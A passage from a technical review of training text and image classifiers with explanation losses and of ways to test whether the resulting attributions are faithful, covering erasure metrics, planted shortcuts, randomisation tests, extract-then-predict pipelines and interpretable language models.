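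Hase and colleagues had already tried similar training in 2021, adding a copy of each text with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points.

Many explanation scores got worse with the newly trained classifiers. For BoolQ, Hase and colleagues tried many random selections of words and kept the most comprehensive one. It scored 55.8 percentage points with ordinary classifiers and 31.6 with the newly trained ones. They conclude that unfamiliar texts had made high scores too easy to find. The new classifiers may also have become more tolerant of missing words, which lowers comprehensiveness. But on sentence pairs, integrated gradients improved on both measures, and comprehensiveness rose from 34.0 to 43.2.

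Training on random masks therefore resolves the objection about unfamiliar texts, but only for classifiers trained that way. It only partly resolves the Goodhart objection, because a network could still use the mask token to recognize masked texts and treat them differently from complete ones. Random masking does little to encourage this, provided that the erasure scores are not also part of the loss. Researchers training gradients to match a target could add masked texts to the training data and use comprehensiveness and sufficiency only in the final test.

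### A loss that was not about explanations

Training can change these scores even when the loss has nothing to do with explanations. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained LegalBERT to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case concerns. To weaken stereotypes, they added a loss that pushes apart the vectors of opposite words related to warmth and competence.

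The loss did not make predictions fairer, and F1 changed only from 0.670 to 0.656, which is within the variation between runs. But sufficiency became worse in all five runs. The table gives the averages when the researchers kept only the highest-scoring tokens and masked the rest:

| Tokens kept | SHAP, ordinary → with the loss | Integrated gradients, ordinary → with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 → 0.160 | 0.128 → 0.168 |
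| 5% | 0.128 → 0.170 | 0.126 → 0.195 |
| 10% | 0.128 → 0.180 | 0.124 → 0.257 |

Comprehensiveness stayed about the same. When El Kacemi and colleagues paired the words at random, so that the loss was unrelated to stereotypes, sufficiency with 5 per cent of tokens still rose from 0.123 to 0.162.

The researchers interpret this as a loss of faithfulness but acknowledge that masked texts are unfamiliar to the classifier. The figures suggest that this unfamiliarity explains much of the result. For the ordinary classifier, keeping ten times as many tokens barely changed sufficiency, so the score seems to depend mostly on how the classifier responds to a text that is almost entirely masked. For the classifier trained with the added loss, keeping more of the supposedly important tokens made the score worse. The SHAP scores may also be unreliable, because the researchers used 128 altered copies of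 each text to score up to 512 tokens.

### Comparing with random words

As the REGEX results on grocery reviews showed, raw scores need a comparison with random selections of the same size on the same trained classifier. For comprehensiveness, the relative score is

$$\big[p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\big]-\big[p(x)-\bar p(x\setminus r_{\text{rand}})\big]=\bar p(x\setminus r_{\text{rand}})-p(x\setminus r)$$

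where $\bar p$ is the average over many random selections. The confidence on the full text cancels, so a classifier can't improve its relative score just by becoming more confident.

Suppose training raises an attribution's comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.55, but also raises the score of random words from 0.10 to 0.40. The raw score has almost doubled, while the score relative to random words has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15. The classifier has become more fragile, and the attribution has become slightly worse at finding the words that matter.

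Erasing randomly selected words reveals a classifier that has become fragile or tolerant in general, but may miss one that has learned to recognise its own highlighted words. For instance, a detector trained on attention-based explanations might respond only when its highlighted words are missing. Random words would then score low, making the relative score look excellent. Detecting this requires changing the text in ways that the training did not use.

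## Tests that do not depend on the trained explanation

Researchers can test an attribution against a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. They add a cue that determines the label, check from the predictions that the classifier follows it, and then see whether the attribution highlights it. The check on the classifier uses no attribution, so an explanation loss can't influence it just by changing the gradients.

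### Planting a cue in text

Bastings and colleagues added tokens that appear in none of the original texts, such as "#0" and "#1", to the classifier's vocabulary. They then copied random texts, gave each copy a random label and inserted the token for that label at a random position. A glowing review containing "#0" could therefore be labelled negative. The copies made the training set 20 per cent larger.

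They used three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label on its own.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the last two kinds, they also inserted single invented tokens into some original texts without changing the labels. Otherwise the classifier could have treated any invented token as a sign of an artificial text.

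Two checks showed that the classifiers relied on the cue. Classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on test texts that all contained the cue. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Learning the cue lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 points.

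The table shows how well several attribution methods found the cue in short film reviews. Each score is the average share of the cue's tokens that appear among the one or two highest-ranked tokens, depending on the cue's length.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
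| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it found only about half of each two-token cue. Input times gradient found BERT's single token in only 29 per cent of reviews. A method that works on one network therefore needs testing again on another. Each result comes from a single training run.

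These classifiers were trained without an explanation loss. To test such a loss, a researcher can plant a cue such as "#0" in the training texts, train a classifier with the loss, and compare its predictions with the attribution that the loss guided. If the classifier still follows the cue on 99 per cent of test texts but the attribution ranks "gorgeous" above "#0", the training has hidden the classifier's reliance on the cue. If the classifier follows the cue on only 50 per cent of test texts, the training has removed that reliance.

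### Training against a planted cue

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, tested Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty on long film reviews with a planted cue. They measured accuracy separately for each group of reviews, because a classifier that follows the cue does poorly on groups where the cue is misleading. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs.

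| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 71.4 ± 2.3 | 64.7 ± 19.7 |
| Penalty also covering random nearby points | 78.2 ± 3.6 | 74.0 ± 5.4 |
| Penalty also covering steep nearby points | 86.8 ± 2.7 | 83.0 ± 12.3 |

The ordinary classifier got almost every review in the worst group wrong, as it would if it followed the cue. The gradient penalty clearly reduced reliance on the cue, though by very different amounts from run to run. This reduction is direct evidence that penalising gradients can change what a text classifier relies on. The results don't include a classifier trained on the same reviews without the cue, so they don't show how much reliance remained.

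The last two rows address the saturation problem. Their penalty is meant to keep the gradient at the marked tokens small across a region around the text:

$$\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\varepsilon}\ \big\lVert m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert$$

Here $m$ is 1 for irrelevant tokens and 0 for relevant ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the region. If the slope is at most $\delta$ all the way from a token's embedding to a replacement at distance $r$, the replacement can change the output by at most $\delta r$. In the earlier tanh example, the slope was 0.0018 at the word but 10 halfway between the word and its absence, so checking a region that includes the halfway point would reveal the word's effect. The two versions in the table only search for steep points, so they can miss some.

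*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) confirmed Ross and colleagues' finding that the ordinary gradient penalty restored normal accuracy. On images of handwritten digits with planted squares, the penalty raised accuracy from 78.9 to 98.8 per cent.

### Cues that occur naturally

A classifier may not use a cue that predicts the label in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested this for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They had a language model propose cues and used statistical tests to select ten that were associated with a label. GPT-4o then rewrote texts to remove each cue while keeping the correct label, and the researchers measured how much the probability of the associated label fell.

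BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten. An attribution for either model would therefore be right if it gave the combination little weight.

Rewriting keeps the text fluent, which avoids much of the unfamiliarity caused by deleting words. But it can also change other things, and some edits removed several cues at once. Of 100 accepted edits that were checked, 94 kept the correct label.

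For sentiment, none of the 13 cues tested had a significant effect, but the classifiers may still have used sentiment words. The edits had to keep each review's label, so a rewritten positive review presumably still contained other positive wording. The test measures whether a particular cue matters when the meaning stays the same, so it is better suited to detecting shortcuts than legitimate reasons for a label.

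### Accuracy, reliance and explanations on images

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured several effects of explanation losses on the same image classifiers. The classifiers had to identify pictures of clothing placed on photographs. Each training set had one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the label in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of training images. In the shifted test it matched 10 per cent of the time, which is chance for ten classes.

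They trained a convolutional network, ResNet18, and a vision transformer with each of four additional losses:

| Loss | What it trains |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Predicting the right label from the clothing alone, on a plain background |
| Uncertainty | Giving every class the same probability when the clothing is covered |
| Invariance | Small gradients outside the clothing |
| Alignment | A gradient map that matches the outline of the clothing |

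Sufficiency raised average accuracy under the shortcut shift by up to 4.8 points. Invariance and alignment, the two losses that constrain attributions, raised it by at most 1.6 points but increased the share of the attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 points on average. Matching the human rationale was therefore much easier than changing what the classifier relied on. The main results use the $\lambda$ with the highest accuracy on the shifted test, so they probably overstate the accuracy gains somewhat.

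Sufficiency training worked best against patches and strongly correlated backgrounds, because showing only the clothing removes them. It worked less well against the tint, which also covered the clothing. Models that improved on the shifted test often became less accurate on images where the shortcut still worked.

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured reliance by testing the classifiers on images of only the clothing and images of only the shortcut. Sufficiency usually improved the clothing score relative to the shortcut score, but this is partly because it trains on the same kind of clothing-only image. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts is a fairer test.

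No loss reliably improved faithfulness, measured by altering pixels in order of importance. On the most strongly correlated backgrounds, the sufficiency loss made ResNet18 more accurate under the shift and more dependent on the clothing, but faithfulness scores fell for all six attribution methods tested.

### Why a shortcut can be easy to explain

As with the "movie" shortcut, an attribution that marks a patch in the corner of an image is faithful if the classifier relies on that patch. The attribution also does well on erasure tests, because removing the patch changes the prediction and removing everything else does not.

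The score that Dembinsky and colleagues used shows how much this can matter:

$$\text{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(L_i-M_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\tfrac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

$M_i$ is 1 if the prediction is unchanged after altering the $i$ most important parts of the input, and 0 otherwise. $L_i$ is defined the same way for the $i$ least important parts. The weight $w_i$ is 1 at the first step and shrinks quickly after that.

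Take two classifiers whose inputs have five parts. One depends only on a shortcut, and the other depends equally on all five parts and keeps its prediction as long as any three remain. Suppose the attribution is exactly right in both cases:

| Classifier | $M_1$ to $M_5$ | $L_1$ to $L_5$ | DDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shortcut | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.792 |
| Uses five parts equally | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

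The second classifier scores zero because every order of removal has the same effect, even though its attribution correctly gives all five parts equal scores. Training that replaces one strong cue with several weaker ones can therefore worsen the score without worsening the attribution. Training that concentrates a classifier's reliance on one word can likewise improve the score without improving the attribution.

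This doesn't explain every fall in faithfulness. With strongly correlated patches, combining all four losses made ResNet18 more accurate under the shift and more dependent on the clothing. Its explanations became much more plausible, but their faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanations' focus on the clothing increased more than the classifier's actual reliance on it.

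### Transfer to non-guided attributions

If training really changes what a classifier relies on, attributions from methods that the loss didn't train should also change. Ferreira and colleagues ran this test on text and found that guiding the last layer's attention left most non-guided attributions nearly unchanged.

Testing a model with a second explanation method is more informative when that method works differently from the trained one. Dembinsky and colleagues trained ordinary input gradients, and the improvements in plausibility transferred best to integrated gradients and to SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The improvements were smaller and less consistent for LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which all alter parts of the image and measure the output. Agreement between two gradient methods is therefore weak evidence that training changed what the model relies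 on.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, tested transfer in the other direction, also on images. Their attribution method, LIMA, searches for the image regions that best support a prediction by measuring the network's output with different regions present. They trained the network so that LIMA would choose matching regions in an image and its flipped or rotated copy. For comparison, they used Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method that their loss did not use.

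The figures below show how much of each attribution map fell on the object, before and after training:

| Network | LIMA (guided) | Grad-ECLIP (non-guided) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller vision transformer | 0.551 → 0.683 | 0.740 → 0.750 |
| Larger vision transformer | 0.555 → 0.669 | 0.448 → 0.505 |

Almost none of the improvement transferred on the smaller network, and about half did on the larger one. Jiao and colleagues call the transfer partial. They also measured whether the highest point of each map lay on the object, and on the larger network this improved more for Grad-ECLIP than for LIMA. Both measures concern plausibility, so they don't show which attribution better describes the network.

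If the effect of training does not transfer to a non-guided attribution, the training may have changed only the guided attribution, or the non-guided one may be too inaccurate to detect a real change. Successful transfer is also ambiguous because the methods may share a flaw. For instance, the logit shift that Srinivas and Fleuret described can distort gradients, integrated gradients and deletion tests if they all use a single logit.

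Dembinsky and colleagues computed occlusion, LIME and SHAP from the logit of the predicted class, so a shift common to all the logits could affect their transfer results. Using probabilities or differences between logits would rule this out. A researcher can also compare each attribution with the effect of rewriting the text to see whether the methods agree on the right answer.

### New initialisations and random weights

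Randomisation tests check whether an attribution depends on what the classifier learned. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pretrained encoder. The two classifiers in a pair made the same prediction on most texts. Zafar and colleagues also took one trained classifier, kept its encoder, and replaced the weights of its upper layers with random ones.

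The comparison uses the top 25 per cent of tokens in each case. The table gives the number of shared tokens as a percentage of all distinct tokens in the two sets, averaged over four datasets and four encoders.

| Attribution | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and its randomised version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
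| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

For the gradient norm, replacing the upper layers with random weights changed the top tokens no more than training a second classifier did. The chain rule suggests why. If $h$ is the encoder's output, $J_i$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to token $i$, and $v$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to $h$, then

$$\nabla_{x_i}f=J_i^{\top}v$$

If the upper layers are random, so that the components of $v$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared gradient norm is $\sigma^2\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$, where $\lVert J_i\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J_i$. The ranking then depends on how strongly each token affects the encoder's output, not on how the classifier uses that output. The randomised and trained classifiers share an encoder, so their rankings should overlap somewhat.

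Training with an explanation loss could exploit this by making the encoder respond strongly to "gorgeous" and other sentiment words in every text, so that their gradients are large whatever the upper layers do. To check for this, a researcher can randomise the upper layers and measure agreement with the human rationales again. If agreement stays high, it is weak evidence of how the classifier uses those words. This doesn't prove that the attribution is wrong, because a strong response to relevant words may be useful for classification.

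Some attribution methods that alter the text are also insensitive to randomising the model's weights. *Double Trouble* (2021) randomised the last layer of BERT classifiers and found this insensitivity in a method that replaces words with a language model's suggestions. For images, Jiao and colleagues randomised more and more of a network's weights and saw the Grad-ECLIP maps change, but they judged this by eye.

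Zafar and colleagues also found that attributions for the randomised classifiers did better than random scores on an erasure test. They treat this as a failure, but an attribution can correctly describe how a network with random weights depends on its input. A good erasure score is therefore not evidence that a classifier has learned anything useful.

Differences between trained classifiers are also hard to interpret, because two classifiers can make the same predictions for different reasons. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) found that ALTI attributions agreed more across ten BERT training runs than gradient-based ones did. *More Than Words* (2021) found that scoring whole sentences instead of tokens also mostly improved agreement. Greater agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifiers rely on the same parts of the text, which one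 can check by planting the same cue for every run.

### Interventions on internal activations

Changing a word in the input shows whether it affects the prediction, but not how. To find out how, researchers can run a network on two versions of a text and copy selected internal activations from one run into the other. If copying an activation changes the prediction, the information it carries affects the output.

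Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews. They planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's in negative reviews, in about 0.3 per cent of the training data. When a test review contained the name associated with the wrong label, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points.

Eshuijs and colleagues then compared reviews containing the actor linked to negative reviews with the same reviews containing a random name. The shortcut depended mainly on the first layer's processing of the name and on a few attention heads in later layers. When they copied only the activations along this route into the run with the random name, accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points. The name itself lowered it by 19.5 points, so the route accounted for a little over half of the effect. Switching off those attention heads reduced the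 average effect of misleading names from 30 points to 6.

Similar interventions could test whether an explanation loss hides a classifier's reliance on a word in layers that the guided attribution doesn't cover. Suppose the classifier's last layer attends to "gorgeous" but not "movie". A researcher could replace "movie" with a neutral word, run the classifier on the edited text, and copy the vector at "gorgeous" from just before the last layer into a run on the original text. If the prediction changes, "movie" was influencing it through that vector. These experiments have limits, because the copied activations may form combinations that never occur normally, and other parts of the network may compensate when some are switched off.

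Eshuijs and colleagues studied a model trained without an explanation loss. Ferreira and colleagues compared attributions layer by layer in classifiers trained with explanation losses, but did not change any activations. Dembinsky and colleagues altered only the images. These experiments do not establish whether explanation losses remove the internal pathway through which a shortcut affects predictions or only make it less visible.

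### Evidence and rival explanations

An attribution should also reflect how strongly a classifier relies on a cue, and researchers can vary that strength by planting cues in the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues found that names in 1 per cent of the training reviews determined nearly every prediction, while names in 0.1 per cent had a smaller but significant effect. A faithful attribution should give the names less weight in the second case.

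| Observation | Rival account it leaves open | Test that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower explanation loss | The gradients changed, but the classifier relies on the same words as before | Replace marked and unmarked words in fluent texts, and compare the changes in probability with those of an ordinary classifier |
| Unchanged accuracy | The explanation loss had little effect, or the classifier still uses a shortcut that works on the test data | Report how low the explanation loss fell, and test on texts where the shortcut points to the wrong label |
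| Better erasure scores | The classifier became more fragile or more tolerant of missing words, or learned to recognise altered texts | Compare with random words on the same classifier, then repeat with kinds of edits that training did not use |
| Agreement across attribution methods | The methods share a flaw, such as sensitivity to a shift in all the logits | Use probabilities or logit differences, and compare each method with the measured effects of changing words |
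| Recovery of a planted cue | The attribution finds a single strong, artificial cue but misses weaker or more complex evidence | Plant ordinary words and two-word cues at several strengths, and check that the scores rise and fall with measured reliance |

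## Other ways to get faithful explanations, and what they cost

An explanation loss makes one network both predict and explain, which can cost accuracy and doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. Four alternatives divide the work differently:

| Approach | Guarantee | Possible loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based explanation loss | None about reliance | Small at a low weight, larger when training forces the loss down |
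| Separate explainer for a fixed classifier | The predictions stay the same | None |
| Classifier that reads only extracted words | Other words can't reach that classifier | Whatever the missing words would have contributed |
| Language model with interpretable parts | The scores add up exactly to the output | Uncertain, because the models compared also differ in other ways |
| Language model that states its reasons | None | Large on some tasks |

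### Training only an explainer

A second network, the explainer, can learn to produce an attribution for each text while the classifier's weights stay fixed, so the classifier's accuracy can't change. However, the explainer needs a training target, and nobody has a set of correct attributions.

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a target from existing attribution methods. For text, they ran eight of these methods on every training example, including integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion, which removes one word at a time. They dropped near-duplicates, then scored the remaining attributions on ten measures of faithfulness, most of which remove words and record how the output changes. They discarded any attribution that fell into roughly the bottom fifth on any measure.

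The explainer, a transformer with eight layers, learns from the surviving attributions $s$ and from the classifier's own behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\big(1-\tau[\phi(x),\,s]\big)-(1-\alpha)\,\tau\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\phi(x)_i,\ f(x)-f(x\setminus I)\Big]$$

Here $\phi(x)$ denotes the explainer's scores, $\tau$ is a correlation, and $I$ runs over random groups of words. The second correlation is high if removing groups with high total scores also causes large changes. Training starts with $\alpha$ near 1, so the explainer first imitates the existing methods, and then lowers $\alpha$ towards 0.

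Guo and colleagues prove that scores which maximise the second correlation for every choice of groups would be optimal on all ten measures. Such scores don't always exist. Suppose a classifier gives the text "not bad" a 0.80 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.10, "not" alone 0.30 and an empty text 0.50. Removing "bad" lowers the probability, so "bad" needs a score above zero, which makes the total for both words higher than the score for "not". But removing both words lowers the probability by only 0.30, while removing just "not" lowers it by 0.70, so the total also needs to be lower than the score for "not".

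On film reviews, the explainer had the best average rank of nine methods (2.1 for a transformer classifier and 2.3 for an LSTM). On news topics, it only tied for first, with occlusion for the transformer (2.7) and with occlusion and a version of SHAP for the LSTM (2.9). Occlusion was clearly better on some individual measures. When Guo and colleagues removed words from news articles in order of importance, the transformer's average remaining probability was 0.163 with occlusion and 0.277 with the explainer (lower is better).

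These rankings favour the explainer because the measures used to score it were also used to select its training targets. LIME and Kernel SHAP were also weak competitors because they had only ten altered copies of each text, far too few to estimate separate scores for a hundred or more words.

The explainer's clearest advantage is speed. Explaining one news article for the transformer took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 26 for occlusion and 58 for integrated gradients. The explainer is this fast because it doesn't use the classifier after training. But if a developer later updates the classifier and it picks up a shortcut, the explainer will keep giving the same explanations.

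*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) uses human rationales as the target instead. Its explainer, ExpNet, has only 417 parameters and estimates the chance that a person would mark a given token. Its input for each token is 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, 12 from the classification token to that token and 12 in the opposite direction. People supplied the training rationales for hate speech, but the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied those for film reviews and for detecting ungrammatical sentences.

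Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of these tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table gives the F1 score for agreement with marked words:

| Test data | ExpNet | Best of 12 other methods | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.258 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.468 | 0.356 | 0.387 |
| Hate speech | 0.473 | 0.396 | 0.293 |

On ungrammatical sentences, randomly chosen words scored higher than all 12 established methods, and the lower end of ExpNet's 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.389, barely above the random score. The other methods also had to mark a fixed number of words per text, while ExpNet could mark any number. On a measure based solely on how the words are ranked, ExpNet came first only on the film reviews.

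All these scores measure plausibility, and one of Mihaila's comparisons shows how much that can differ from faithfulness. On hate speech, a version of ExpNet that was given only the attention from each token to the classification token scored 0.503, higher than the full version. In the last layer, that attention affects only the final vectors of the ordinary tokens. The classifier discards those vectors, so the most plausible explanations came from attention weights that had no effect on the prediction.

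### Predicting from extracted words alone

Another approach restricts what the classifier can read. Jain and colleagues call their version FRESH, and it has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score every word, for example with gradients or attention.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the unbroken passage with the highest total score.
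3. Train a second classifier on the extracted words alone, and use it for all predictions.

The scores in the first step don't have to be faithful, because the second classifier receives only the words selected using those scores.

Earlier methods trained the selection and the classifier together. Because selecting words isn't a differentiable step, a method from 2016 used reinforcement learning, which made its results unstable. On short film reviews its F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five runs when it selected separate words, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. The table gives average F1, using whichever way of selecting words did better:

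| Data | Share of text kept | Full text | 2016 method | FRESH with gradients | FRESH with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Medical trial abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

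The loss ranges from 1 point on long film reviews to 9 on short ones. The short reviews average 17 words, so the second classifier receives only three or four.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the extracted words were the important ones. Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify long film reviews from extracts. They were right 92 per cent of the time with FRESH's passages and 84 per cent with random passages of the same length. Almost any 30 per cent of a long review seems to reveal whether the reviewer liked the film.

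Li and colleagues tested whether REGEX, their combination of robustness training and attention alignment, leads to better extracts. They used DeepLIFT and other methods to extract words from ordinary BERT classifiers and from REGEX classifiers, then trained new classifiers on the extracts. These are the F1 scores with DeepLIFT, averaged over five runs:

| Data | Share of text kept | Ordinary BERT, full text | Words from ordinary BERT | Words from REGEX |
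|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 90.1 | 84.4 | 87.3 |
| IMDB | 2% | 91.1 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| Yelp | 10% | 96.9 | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| Amazon music | 20% | 70.6 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| Amazon groceries | 20% | 70.2 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| Amazon instruments | 20% | 71.5 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

REGEX improved the extracts on all six datasets. On five of them, F1 was still 0.8 to 3.5 points lower with the extracts than with the full text. On Yelp it was 0.2 points higher, which is too small a difference to show that reading less made the classifier better.

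The attribution method mattered more than REGEX did. With integrated gradients, the Yelp classifier scored only 71.2. (The paper prints the same REGEX scores for integrated gradients and input times gradient in all 18 pairings of training and test data, so one of the columns may be a copying error.)

REGEX helped most on unfamiliar texts. When Li and colleagues trained on Yelp, tested on SST and selected words by attention times its gradient, F1 rose from 59.3 with ordinary extracts to 82.0 with REGEX extracts. A classifier that read the full text scored 86.8.

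### What the extracted words can hide

The guarantee covers only the second classifier. The first classifier processes the whole text, and the words it selects can encode its prediction. In an extreme case, it could keep "the" from every review it classifies as positive and "a" from every other review. If every review contains both words and the first classifier is 95 per cent accurate, the second can reach 95 per cent by learning this code. The explanation "the" would correctly show what the second classifier received, but not why the review is positive.

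FRESH doesn't reward the first classifier for developing such a code, because that classifier finishes training before the second one starts. But the choice of words can reveal the first classifier's label even without a code. Suppose a review calls a film both "gorgeous" and "dull", and the first classifier labels the review positive because of the shortcut "movie". An unfaithful attribution for "positive" might then select "gorgeous". The second classifier receives only that word and also predicts positive, so "movie" has determined the final prediction without appearing in the explanation.

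Hsia and colleagues gamed EVAL-X with ten typical words per review, which shows how much such a selection can convey. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH doesn't readily show why it selected particular words or how the second classifier uses them.

Testing the whole system would reveal this kind of hidden reliance. A researcher could replace "movie" with "film" in the original review, extract the words again and run the second classifier on them. If the extract changes from "gorgeous" to "dull" and the prediction changes with it, the system relies on "movie".

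### Language models with interpretable parts

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues described Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose structure supports explanations from the start of training. It learns by filling in masked tokens, so texts with masked words resemble its training inputs. Masking a word and recording the change in the output measures how much that word matters. This test satisfies the validity condition that ordinary erasure tests fail.

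The model also has a concept module just before its output layer. The module represents a text as a combination of concepts, over 33,000 of which have a written description such as a topic or a style. The logit for an output token $y$ is then an exact sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that no concept explains. If a concept for praise contributes 2.5 to the logit for "positive", removing that contribution lowers the logit by exactly 2.5.

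The sum is exact, but it doesn't explain how the earlier layers determine which concepts apply. A concept's description can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The logit shift that Srinivas and Fleuret described can affect the contributions to a single logit.

About 88 per cent of the model's output passes through the concept module, but that includes undescribed concepts the model learned for itself, which outnumber the described ones by three to one. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the unexplained remainder, which would raise the figure to 100 per cent, but kept it because the model became much less capable without it.

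Their comparison with other models suggests a moderate loss of accuracy. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Six models of similar size averaged 57.8, ranging from 48.2 for Llama 2 to 67.3 for OLMo 2, but their developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The gap was wider among versions trained to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B at 33.6 and five other models averaging 45.4. The models also differ in data and design, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the loss caused by making the model interpretable.

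A better-controlled comparison used smaller models trained on the same data with and without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module raises the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. In their fits for ordinary left-to-right models, a thousandfold increase in computation multiplied the loss by 0.66 without the module and by 0.62 with it, which would mean that the gap shrinks. They caution that this is partly an artefact, because the smallest models do unusually badly with the module, which makes up about 89 per cent of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. The results are good evidence that the gap doesn't grow with scale, but they don't measure it at 8 billion parameters.

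Masking too much of the training text lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. During the main training run, the average share of masked tokens rose towards 80 per cent, and MMLU scores began to fall about halfway through. In a short follow-up experiment, continuing with heavy masking gave a score of 28.0 per cent, while drawing the masking rate uniformly from the whole range gave 41.6 per cent.

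This approach also requires more computing power than most people who need a text classifier have. The main training run used 320 processors for about three weeks, whereas fine-tuning BERT with an explanation loss takes hours on one processor.

### Language models that name their reasons

A language model can also classify a text and then write which word mattered most. Its structure does not connect the written answer to the computation behind the prediction, so any faithfulness has to come from training. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (December 2025) tested this kind of training on Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

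The researchers replaced each word of a text in turn with a "redacted" marker and found the word whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's prediction. They then trained the model on 50,000 examples to give that word as its explanation. In other versions, they trained it to rewrite the text with that word redacted, or to replace the word so that the prediction would change. An explanation counted as faithful if following it changed the prediction.

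The table shows how often explanations are faithful when the model names a word. It gives accuracy after training as a range because accuracy depends on which of the three kinds of explanation the model learned.

| Model and task | Faithful before (%) | Faithful after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0 | 30.0 | 73.7 | 70.0–80.4 |
| 7B, sentence pairs | 19.9 | 45.7 | 76.0 | 68.5–74.0 |
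| 7B, news topics | 24.8 | 19.9 | 75.0 | 53.2–74.3 |
| 13B, sentiment | 14.0 | 25.5 | 71.2 | 77.3–79.5 |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 17.7 | 29.9 | 81.4 | 65.3–70.3 |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5 | 28.1 | 81.5 | 59.7–81.8 |

Across all three kinds of explanation, faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on correct labels alone didn't produce these gains, so they came from the explanations.

The low scores partly reflect a strict test. Before training, removing even the word found by the search reversed only 34 per cent of the 7B model's sentiment predictions and 30 per cent of the 13B model's. Removing any single word evidently leaves most predictions unchanged, so a score of 30 is close to the best possible. Training may also have changed how easily predictions reverse. To check, the researchers would have needed to repeat the search on the trained models and compare the named words with random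 ones.

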